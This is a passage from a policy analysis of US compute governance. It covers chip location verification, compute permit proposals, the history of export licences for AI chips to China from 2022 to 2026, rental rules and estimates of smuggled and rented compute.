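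Location signals depend on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light cannot travel further than that and back in that time. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays, so inspectors would have to follow it up. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, or try to extract the key so that a machine in Malaysia could sign replies for a chip in China.

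Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could build the safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Both could be right. Nvidia already offers a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. But unlike a customer who wants to know where his chips are, a smuggler might tamper with them.

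The act might also be weaker than its name suggests. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and the department would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the department could choose "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for by moving the evidence. Rehman has no legal experience, but the point is sound. Inspectors who give weeks of notice can count the chips in a building but might not learn where those chips were the month before.

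Other proposed functions would control how people use a chip, not just where it is. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on networking that could prevent a chip from exchanging data at full speed with more than a small group of other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so these limits would slow training much more than they would slow the use of a small finished model. Training methods that need less communication would make the limits less effective. They also consider remote enforcement, in which an authority could disable a chip or refuse to renew its permission to run, and multiparty control, in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run. In 2024 they noted that some ideas for governing compute were already in pilots while others still needed fundamental research. Location verification is much closer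 to use than remote enforcement or multiparty control.

### Allocating and pricing compute

Governments can also supply compute. They choose how much to buy, who receives it and for which projects, which changes what universities and small companies can attempt. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme for researchers in January 2024, and in 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is less than 1% of the number of chips that BIS approved for China in six months. Officials see the applications and can check the results, though a recipient may also use the compute for commercial work or for a project it would otherwise have paid for itself. Sastry and colleagues also consider a joint international project and ways to speed up beneficial uses relative to others.

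A price on compute would instead make large training runs more expensive. No country seems to have adopted a general one. The closest is the 25% fee on H200 sales to China, which applies only to one group of foreign buyers and leaves American developers' costs unchanged. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits under the cap. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and misuse risk, and developers with better results would need fewer permits for the same run.

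In a hypothetical case, a permit costs $20 million and a training run ordinarily needs ten permits. A developer with good safeguards has a multiplier of 0.8 and pays $160 million, while one with poor safeguards has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $300 million. The second developer could save $140 million by matching the first's safeguards. If the regulator issues too many permits and the price drops to $2 million, the saving is only $14 million.

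The proposal thus contains two instruments, a cap that affects the pace of development and multipliers that affect how much developers gain from safety. A regulator who loosens the cap can preserve the incentive for safety by spreading the multipliers further apart, unless the permit price falls to zero. Prices crashed in Europe's early carbon market because governments issued too many permits. Christoph notes that emissions under the European scheme have since fallen by about 47%, but cautions that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas the same amount of compute can train a harmless weather model or a dangerous system. The multipliers must account for that difference, so the proposal depends on the quality of the evaluations. Developers could also split their runs to avoid needing permits, and Christoph proposes random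 audits and rising penalties to deter cheating.

### Levers and aims

The table shows the likely effect of using each lever more, from the US government's point of view. Two signs mean a stronger effect than one, and 0 means little or no direct effect. Entries with an asterisk rest on evidence, and the others are judgements. Industry income stands in for the economic aims, although other economic aims, such as short waits for American customers, can move in the opposite direction.

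| Lever | Safe development | Military lead | Preventing misuse | Industry income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | 0 | ++ | + | −−* |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | 0 | ++ | 0 | −* |
| Limits on remote rental | 0 | + | + | − |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | 0 | + | ++ | − |
| Reporting of large training runs | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Location verification | 0 | + | 0 | + or − |
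| Public compute for researchers | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Domestic price or permit, weighted by risk | ++ | − | + | −− |

Only two of the 32 entries have an asterisk, and both concern lost sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025, mostly for unsold stock, after the government required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, estimated in 2022 that the first equipment rules would cost it $2–2.5 billion in revenue the following year. For military lead, there is evidence about how many chips China gets and can make, but much less about what its armed forces would have done with more. The entry for public compute under safe development assumes that some of the compute goes to safety researchers. If a government gives all of it to start-ups, the entry may be zero or negative.

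The zeros in the first column are also open to dispute. Supporters of export licences sometimes argue that a larger American lead would give American developers time to be careful. It might, but a developer could also use that time to get further ahead of its American competitors. Another policy, such as a testing requirement, would be needed to make it spend the time on safety.

### How many of the levers are independent

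The first three levers in the table all reduce a rival's supply of compute, which helps the military lead and hurts industry income. A government could set all three at their strictest, add location verification, and still be no closer to its target for safe development.

The rental rule nearly copies chip licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", and said when announcing it that it was bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipment. This makes sense for enforcement, because a ban on buying chips achieves less if the buyer can rent them instead. But the government now has two rules and still roughly one instrument for two goals, military lead and industry income.

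The government could have set different rules for chip sales and rentals. A provider can end a rental contract if it learns that a customer works for the army, but nobody can take back a chip already in Shenzhen. A government that refused sales but allowed closely supervised rentals might therefore give up less income for the same military lead. Rentals also let officials distinguish between uses, as in the exemption for recommender systems. The two levers are near-duplicates mainly because the government changes them together, and BIS could begin to separate them through its case-by-case decisions on rental licences. Coordination could be harder than their shared label suggests, since BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rental rule.

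Equipment controls and chip licences also differ more over a longer period. Refusing chips affects a Chinese developer within months, but it takes years for a refusal of machines to affect what Chinese factories can make. The two may even have opposite effects on China's dependence on American technology. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, but Chinese factories will struggle to make them without good machines. A government that wants China to remain dependent could therefore sell chips and withhold machines, which is roughly what Washington has done since it reopened H200 sales. Whether the two controls count as one instrument or two depends on the government's targets, as in James Tobin's example of monetary and fiscal policy.

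Unlike the supply restrictions, customer checks can also catch criminals with no connection to China. Public allocation adds compute and can direct it to work that companies neglect. A domestic price or permit is the only lever in the table that reduces the American military lead, because it slows only American developers unless other countries adopt it too. A government that uses permits for safety may therefore want stricter export licences to compensate.

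Reporting is harder to classify. It has a different effect from a supply restriction, but a report changes a target only if somebody acts on it. A report that a developer is about to train a dangerous model achieves little if the official who receives it has no power to require tests. Reports can still improve other instruments, because estimating a policy's effects requires facts such as how much compute developers use and how they respond to rules. A government could count reporting as a weak instrument on its own and a much stronger one when combined with testing requirements.

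On these judgements, the eight levers amount to perhaps four or five useful instruments: supply restrictions, customer checks, public allocation, a domestic price, and reporting, if someone can act on the reports. In principle, that would be enough for four targets, but the domestic price does not exist, customer checks are partial, and there is little public compute. The United States also relies most on the levers that are most alike.

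### Whether better hardware would add an instrument

Location verification looks at first like a way to enforce export licences more strictly, which would make an existing instrument more effective without adding a new one. Chipmakers earn money from smuggled chips as well as legal ones, so stopping a smuggler raises the military lead and lowers industry income, as a stricter licence does.

The answer changes if tracking lets officials relax a broader rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers in a third country want 100,000 chips and that 10,000 of them would be diverted to China. Banning all sales there stops the diversion but loses the industry 100,000 sales, or ten for each chip kept out of China. If officials instead allow the sales and use tracking to prevent nine-tenths of the diversion, they keep 9,000 chips out of China and the industry loses 9,000 sales, or one for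 each chip. The two policies give up very different amounts of income for the same gain in military lead, so tracking is an independent instrument for these targets. It would be valuable in Malaysia or Brazil, where most buyers may be honest, but would add little for chips that BIS has licensed for Beijing or that Chinese companies rent in permitted locations, because those chips are already where they are supposed to be.

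Even precise location tracking would not make AI development safer, because a regulator can't tell from a chip's location what model it is running. Functions that control how chips are used could help more. With a networking limit, a government could sell chips that can run small models but are poorly suited to training large ones. Limiting each chip's performance separates those uses only crudely. Multiparty control could stop a domestic developer from starting a risky training run, which no export rule can do. These functions would be new instruments in Tinbergen's sense if they worked against determined owners with physical access to the chips.

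### Privacy and concentrated power

The more precisely a control can distinguish uses, the more its operator has to know about them. A location signal reveals where a chip is. A leaked report on a training run can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and monitoring what a data centre is computing could expose its customers' medical or financial records. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, using techniques that verify a fact without revealing the underlying data, and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. The rental threshold follows the first recommendation, since a customer with a few dozen chips is far below it. But evaders can split their work into pieces small enough to be exempt, and officials can close that gap only by collecting information that links the pieces.

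Christoph worries that monitoring for a permit system could become a tool for "government surveillance of private innovation". Permits could also concentrate the industry, because the richest developers can outbid newcomers. To limit this, the regulator could reserve some permits for small firms. Public allocation also works against concentration, but it gives power to the committee that chooses the recipients.

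The objection is strongest for remote enforcement. Anyone who could disable chips in a foreign data centre could shut down a hospital's software as well as a weapons laboratory, and so could a hacker who stole the keys. Multiparty control would reduce the danger of abuse by one government, but the parties would need to agree quickly in an emergency. Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that Washington can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. The Clipper chip met similar distrust in the 1990s. A government that wants to use chip functions for safety would therefore have to include lost sales when estimating the functions' effects, and treat privacy as a limit that might rule some out.

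## How US chip export licences took on more aims, 2022 to 2026

Washington has relied on chip export licences more than on any other compute control, and their purpose has changed several times. President Biden's government introduced the current controls in October 2022 mainly to slow China's military. By the end of 2026, officials had also used licences to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, protect supplies for American buyers, raise revenue and obtain rare earths from Beijing.

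### From slowing China to managing the world's supply

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, saying that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making" and to commit human rights abuses. Military power and domestic surveillance are different problems, but both were reasons to sell China fewer chips, so one instrument could serve both aims. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

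The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed this loophole by dropping the connection limit, so that a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of its connection speed. The aim hadn't changed, and BIS said it was restricting chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about half the permitted processing performance but fast memory, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones.

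Export licences took on more aims in January 2025, when BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, five days before Biden left office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Under its terms, eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced national caps, and China remained under a near-total ban. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. In a fact sheet, the White House called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

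Licensing was now supposed to keep chips from China, spread American technology among friendly countries, keep the largest data centres in the United States and make foreign operators improve their security. For capped countries such as Poland and India, spreading American technology was a reason for a high cap, but keeping data centres in the United States was a reason for a low one. The rule had several separate settings, so it worked as more than one instrument, but the caps themselves still had to serve conflicting aims. Both Nvidia and the capped countries were unhappy with the result.

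In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that BIS promised a new regime without fully specifying its contents. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

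### Selling permission to export the H20

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed its position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese magnets, and added that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

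Each of these reasons calls for a different licensing policy. An official worried about supercomputers would refuse licences for the H20. One who wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips would allow steady sales for years, because developers who expect another ban have good reason to learn to use Huawei's chips instead. A negotiator needs to be able to stop and restart sales. The three-month ban may have helped in the trade talks, but it probably made dependence on Nvidia look riskier to Chinese companies.

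Raising money became another aim in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down. The arrangement had legal problems, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, forbids fees for considering a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government raised little money because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20.

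### Trading controls for rare earths

The next bargain involved the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies, the Entity List, that cannot buy most controlled American goods without a licence. Before the rule, a company on the list could get around this by buying through a subsidiary that was not on it. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

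On 9 October China greatly expanded its export controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce at the end of the month, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused the Affiliates Rule in November. China suspended its new rare-earth rules and its ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

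Both governments renewed the truce in November 2026, after a video call between their negotiators. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Beijing extended its waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The separate suspension for gallium and the other materials now runs until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The background section of the BIS notice lists the date changes for the American rule but includes no reason for them, and no explanation of why subsidiaries of listed companies would be less of a security risk than in September 2025.

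The exchange may have helped US security, since American arms factories need Chinese magnets. A government might reasonably accept some leakage through subsidiaries to keep producing missiles. Outsiders can't tell whether the exchange made the US military stronger without knowing how much leakage the Affiliates Rule would have stopped.

Bargaining also makes an instrument's setting harder to interpret. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a licensing strictness of 4 gives the desired military lead of 8 and leaves the chip industry an income of 2. A government that expects to make a concession might start at 5 and agree to drop to 4. Industry income is zero until the deal is done, and exporters, allies and Congress can't tell whether 5 was meant to be permanent. Beijing learns that restricting rare earths can loosen American controls, which gives it a reason to restrict them again.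 In *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, though Beijing has used its own export controls in the same way.

### The conditions for selling an H200

The January 2026 rule is the most detailed attempt so far to serve several aims with one licence. BIS previously presumed it would refuse any application to sell an H200 to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies that certain conditions hold. The table matches these conditions to the aims they seem to serve. It also includes a 25% tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule.

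| Condition | Main aim | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Military lead | Quality of each chip |
| No delay to American orders for the exporter's advanced chips | Supply for American buyers | Number of chips |
| No factory capacity diverted from American buyers | Supply for American buyers | Number of chips |
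| Sales to China of at most 50% of the US volume | Military lead | Number of chips |
| No military use and no use in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | Military lead, preventing misuse | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Buyer screens remote users | Military lead, preventing misuse | Who uses the chips |
| Cloud providers and their customers pass on trained models only to disclosed or approved users | Military lead, preventing misuse | Who gets the models |
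| Testing by an independent laboratory in the United States | Enforcing the performance limits | Accuracy of the exporter's figures |
| 25% tariff | Revenue | Price |

The performance limits seem to have been set to include two existing products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a processing performance of about 15,800, and the MI325X, at about 20,900, is just within the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, exceeds it. The new limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule began to require a licence. The H200 processes roughly as fast as the H100, the best chip that Nvidia sold when the controls began.

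The target had also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This limit is much easier to meet than Sullivan's goal of a lead as large as possible. BIS nevertheless classified the rule as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security", which exempted it from Trump's order to cut regulation.

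The 50% cap is looser than it sounds because the US volume it is measured against includes everything sold since the chip first went on sale. If American customers bought a million of some chip in each of its first two years, the exporter could send a million to China in the third, when American buyers may have moved on to a newer model. The preamble counts chips and the legal text counts their total processing performance, but these are equivalent for a single product. The cap also applies to each product separately, so it doesn't limit China's total computing power, which includes the chips that China makes, rents or smuggles.

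The supply conditions could be very strict or hardly matter. They protect American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including chips newer than the one it wants to export. When the factories are full, almost any H200 made for China uses capacity that could have gone to an American customer, so a strict official could refuse nearly everything. But the official would have to know what the factory would have made instead. The exporter knows far more about this than BIS does, and the exporter certifies the answer.

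Laboratory testing is the most puzzling condition, because Nvidia's chips are already well understood and the laboratory only has to test a sample from each batch. But it ensures that chips made in Taiwan enter the United States before they go to China, which makes them subject to the tariff. The tariff covers narrow ranges of performance that fit the H200 and the MI325X, and exempts chips for American data centres. The government could therefore collect its 25% as a lawful tax on imports, without taxing exports. BIS also limited the more lenient review to chips exported from the United States. It still applies a presumption of denial to the same chips if they would go to China directly from another country.

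### Which conditions are separate instruments

BIS can refuse an application that meets every condition, so the conditions narrow its yes-or-no decision but do not replace it. Some of the conditions may still act as independent instruments.

The conditions on numbers together form one instrument, the number of chips, even though they were written for different aims. At any one time, only the tightest limit has an effect. Suppose the 50% cap allows a million chips, spare factory capacity allows 600,000, BIS is willing to approve 900,000, and Chinese customers want 400,000. Then 400,000 chips go to China. Raising the cap to 60% would change nothing, and a stricter view of factory capacity would matter only if it lowered that limit below 400,000.

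The performance limits are partly independent of the number of chips allowed. If only total computing power matters, 4,000 chips may be as good as 1,000 that are four times as fast. But slower chips are less useful for training the largest models, so a government that wanted to sell many chips without helping China train such models could allow large numbers but set low performance limits. The 2023 rule, under which Nvidia designed the H20, had roughly that effect. The January rule raised the limits and also allowed large numbers, which gives up much of the advantage of controlling the two separately.

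Customer screening could also be a separate instrument, because if it worked, BIS could allow more chip sales at the same military risk. But screening is difficult to check, because BIS relies on the exporter, who relies on the buyer's description, although BIS has reserved the right to confirm the facts by any method it chooses. The ban on military use is even harder to apply to AI than to a machine tool. A company can train a general-purpose model for its shopping website, and an army can later use a copy. The condition on passing on trained models is probably meant to prevent this, but a model file is much easier to hide than a machine.

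Whether the tariff is an independent instrument depends on which policy targets are considered. For military lead and industry income, it resembles stricter licensing, since a higher price reduces sales to China and the chipmakers' profits. It differs for government revenue, because the government earns nothing when it refuses a licence. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, the government would collect $7,500 on each one. The 879,868 chips BIS approved by May 2026 would bring in about $6.6 billion if they all shipped, and approving every chip companies requested would bring in nearly four times as much. The tariff adds an instrument but also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales.

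The January package therefore contains perhaps four instruments (number, quality, customers and price), one of which is hard to enforce.

### Approved, not shipped

The public rarely learns how BIS sets these instruments, because licence applications are normally confidential. But in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records that the committee called the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 act.

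BIS approved 25.5% of the 3,444,160 chips that companies asked to sell, according to *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24 (Jeong [정], 2026). Four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies accounted for 272,000, or 31%, of the approved chips. Only Tencent, which accounted for 17%, was on the list during the approval period. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026. The Pentagon's list doesn't legally prevent BIS from granting a licence, because it is separate from BIS's Entity List.

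This division between agencies could make sense. The Pentagon might list any company with military links as a warning, while BIS judges whether a particular sale is dangerous. But this would work only if BIS gave reasons for approving sales to listed companies. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in Biden's National Security Council, told Jeong he doubted that the Commerce Department had reviewed the security risks properly. The department replied that it had examined each case under the January requirements.

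The records also raise doubts about customer screening. Nvidia's applications listed Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, two companies suspected of smuggling chips, as possible installers of the equipment, and Nvidia rated the risk of diversion through them as low. Nvidia says it received approval only for limited quantities under strict conditions. The government had made exporters responsible for assessing the risks of their own sales, although they have an obvious interest in rating those risks as low.

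Yet the approvals had little effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Kessler had called H200 exports minimal in July, and Nvidia said in November that it was not currently supplying the H200 to China. Part of the reason is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. BIS can allow a sale but can't make Chinese companies buy, so it controls less of the outcome than the records suggest.

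Because few chips were shipped, Nvidia and the US government received little money, and Chinese developers had no more reason than before to depend on American chips. For the time being, the effect was similar to that of a ban. But unless BIS revokes the licences or lets them expire, Chinese companies may still get the chips if Beijing relents. To ship all the approved chips within the 50% cap, exporters would need to have sold about 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. Approving every request would have required American sales of about 6.9 million, so the cap may explain some of the gap between requests and approvals.

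The approval rate also gives a rough estimate of how BIS might have weighted military lead against industry income. Suppose that the ideal share of applications to approve is 0% for military lead and 100% for industry income, and that BIS minimises the weighted sum of the squared deviations from these ideals, as in Theil's method. Approving 25.5% then implies that military lead has about 2.9 times the weight of income. The formula is a guess, as BIS has never said it uses it, and some applications may have been waiting for a decision. Officials could correct the estimate by publishing a better figure.

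### Closing gaps abroad

While BIS was approving chip sales to China, it was trying to stop Chinese companies from getting chips elsewhere. The way it had abandoned the AI Diffusion rule left one gap. That rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into its worldwide system. When BIS said it would not enforce the system, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied. It added that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already had "until further notice", but did not define which operators were genuine.

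The confusion lasted a year, and it is a practical drawback of putting several aims in one rule. BIS wanted to drop the caps on friendly countries and keep the restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries, but both were in the same rule. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, it created doubt about everything in it.

Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres narrowed this exemption.

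The rule is meant to stop companies in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from using American chips to train advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the dangers of such models as better weapons, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The last few concern misuse more than the military balance. BIS has chosen the same remedy for all of them, a licence requirement for large-scale rentals. This may hinder a Chinese state laboratory but will do little to stop a propagandist who needs only a small model.

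The new rule is hard to reconcile with the January one. If Tencent wants H200s in Shenzhen, BIS reviews the application case by case. If it wants to own the same chips in Singapore, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal under the January rule. If it wants to rent them in Singapore, it needs a licence under the November rule only above the threshold of about 760 H200s, and BIS again decides case by case. Yet American officials can inspect chips more easily in Singapore than in Shenzhen, so someone who cared only about security would probably make it easier for Tencent to own them in Singapore. One possible explanation is the tariff, since chips bound for Shenzhen under the January rule must first pass through American customs.

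The two rules also differ greatly in scale. If all the chips approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, their combined processing performance would be about 1,160 times the rental threshold. The threshold still has a purpose, because BIS has at least examined the buyers in China, but it is hard to see both rules as steps towards one target.

Besides adding the five countries where BIS fears diversion, the November rule restored older licence requirements for many others that raise security concerns for Washington. It also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster point out that the repeal includes the control on model weights. That was the only one of these controls that applied to exports of the models themselves. The United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion,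 so trade policy and export controls now support each other.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it and will have to grant the licences. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This arrangement may be good coordination, or a sign that the White House no longer trusted BIS with its own policy instrument. Johnson notes that BIS used a procedure, often reserved for emergencies, that let the rule take effect before the public could comment.

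The rule's timing suggests another motive. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it came a week after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over personal relationships, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. Huang later told Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but that the company had not known. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company had been told (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). However, Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its date more than its content.

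### Flexibility and unclear goals

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping licensing flexible. Chips improve quickly, so any fixed limit on performance soon becomes too strict or irrelevant. A ban that made sense when Chinese companies had no alternative may make less sense once Huawei can sell them one, as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has argued. Deciding case by case also lets BIS treat a carmaker differently from a weapons laboratory. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls despite the reversals, which suggests that policy has been less erratic than it looked in the headlines.

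Critics reply that nobody can judge the decisions without knowing what they are for. CEPA's complaint that Washington has never settled its goals predates the licence records, which make it more serious. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Commerce Department seemed to have approved the Chinese sales with little scrutiny while other exporters' applications waited for long periods, and he called for Lutnick and Kessler to testify in public. Mast belongs to the president's party, so the complaint is not just partisan. The 879,868 chips approved might be far too many if the aim is military lead and far too few if it is industry income. Because the department has never ranked these aims, it can defend the number against either objection.

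A flexible instrument can have a precise target. Central banks change interest rates whenever they need to, but many publish the inflation rate they are aiming for. The Bureau of Industry and Security could likewise publish a limit on China's total computing power relative to America's, or a maximum waiting time for American buyers, so that the public could see when it missed its target. It could still decide each licence on its merits.

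Bargaining is the exception, because a negotiator who reveals how many chips she would give up for rare earths will probably have to give up that many. This is a reason to keep concessions secret, but it applies to only one of the aims. It is also a reason to bargain with something else, such as tariffs, whose usual purpose is economic. Otherwise, the dates of trade talks will keep affecting decisions about security. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, comments on the November rule close on 19 January, and China's suspension for gallium ends on 27 January. Officials will therefore be considering whether to tighten the rules on overseas data centres in the same weeks that they are asking Beijing for another extension.

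## Military advantage and commercial strength: what chip restrictions achieve

Chip restrictions create a conflict between military advantage and commercial strength, because both depend on the number and quality of chips that reach China. Supporters of sales see no real conflict, arguing that selling chips pays for American research and keeps Chinese buyers dependent, so it also protects the American lead. If they are right, one instrument can serve both aims, but otherwise the government needs a second one.

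### Fewer chips for China

The case for denial is that restrictions leave China with fewer chips, so its developers train weaker models and run fewer copies of them. According to this argument, the United States then keeps a longer lead in AI, which makes its armed forces stronger relative to China's.

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, using a later count from customs records, finds that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

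Restrictions may not be the only limit on how many chips Chinese AI firms buy. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they have less to spend. But Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, which suggests they wanted more than they could get legally.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power has been smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, this method gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China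 by the number of chips each sells, and gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

Trade statistics provide similar evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

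Even less is known about rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American cloud companies, which hold roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, could have between 670,000 and 9 million left for Chinese customers after American laboratories take their share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't learn how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

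China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, that figure could stay near 1% until 2028.

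Finally, some chips have Washington's permission but not Beijing's. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so if the report is right, Beijing now mostly decides whether these chips reach Chinese developers. The table shows all these quantities on one scale.

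| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Approved for China by May 2026, if all were H200s | about 880,000 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Possibly rented by Chinese companies abroad | 670,000 to 9 million |

BIS's approvals would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year. The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its companies may rent anything from a third of that amount to almost five times that amount. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could therefore matter more for the military aim than the much more public argument over H200 sales.

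### How far behind Chinese models are

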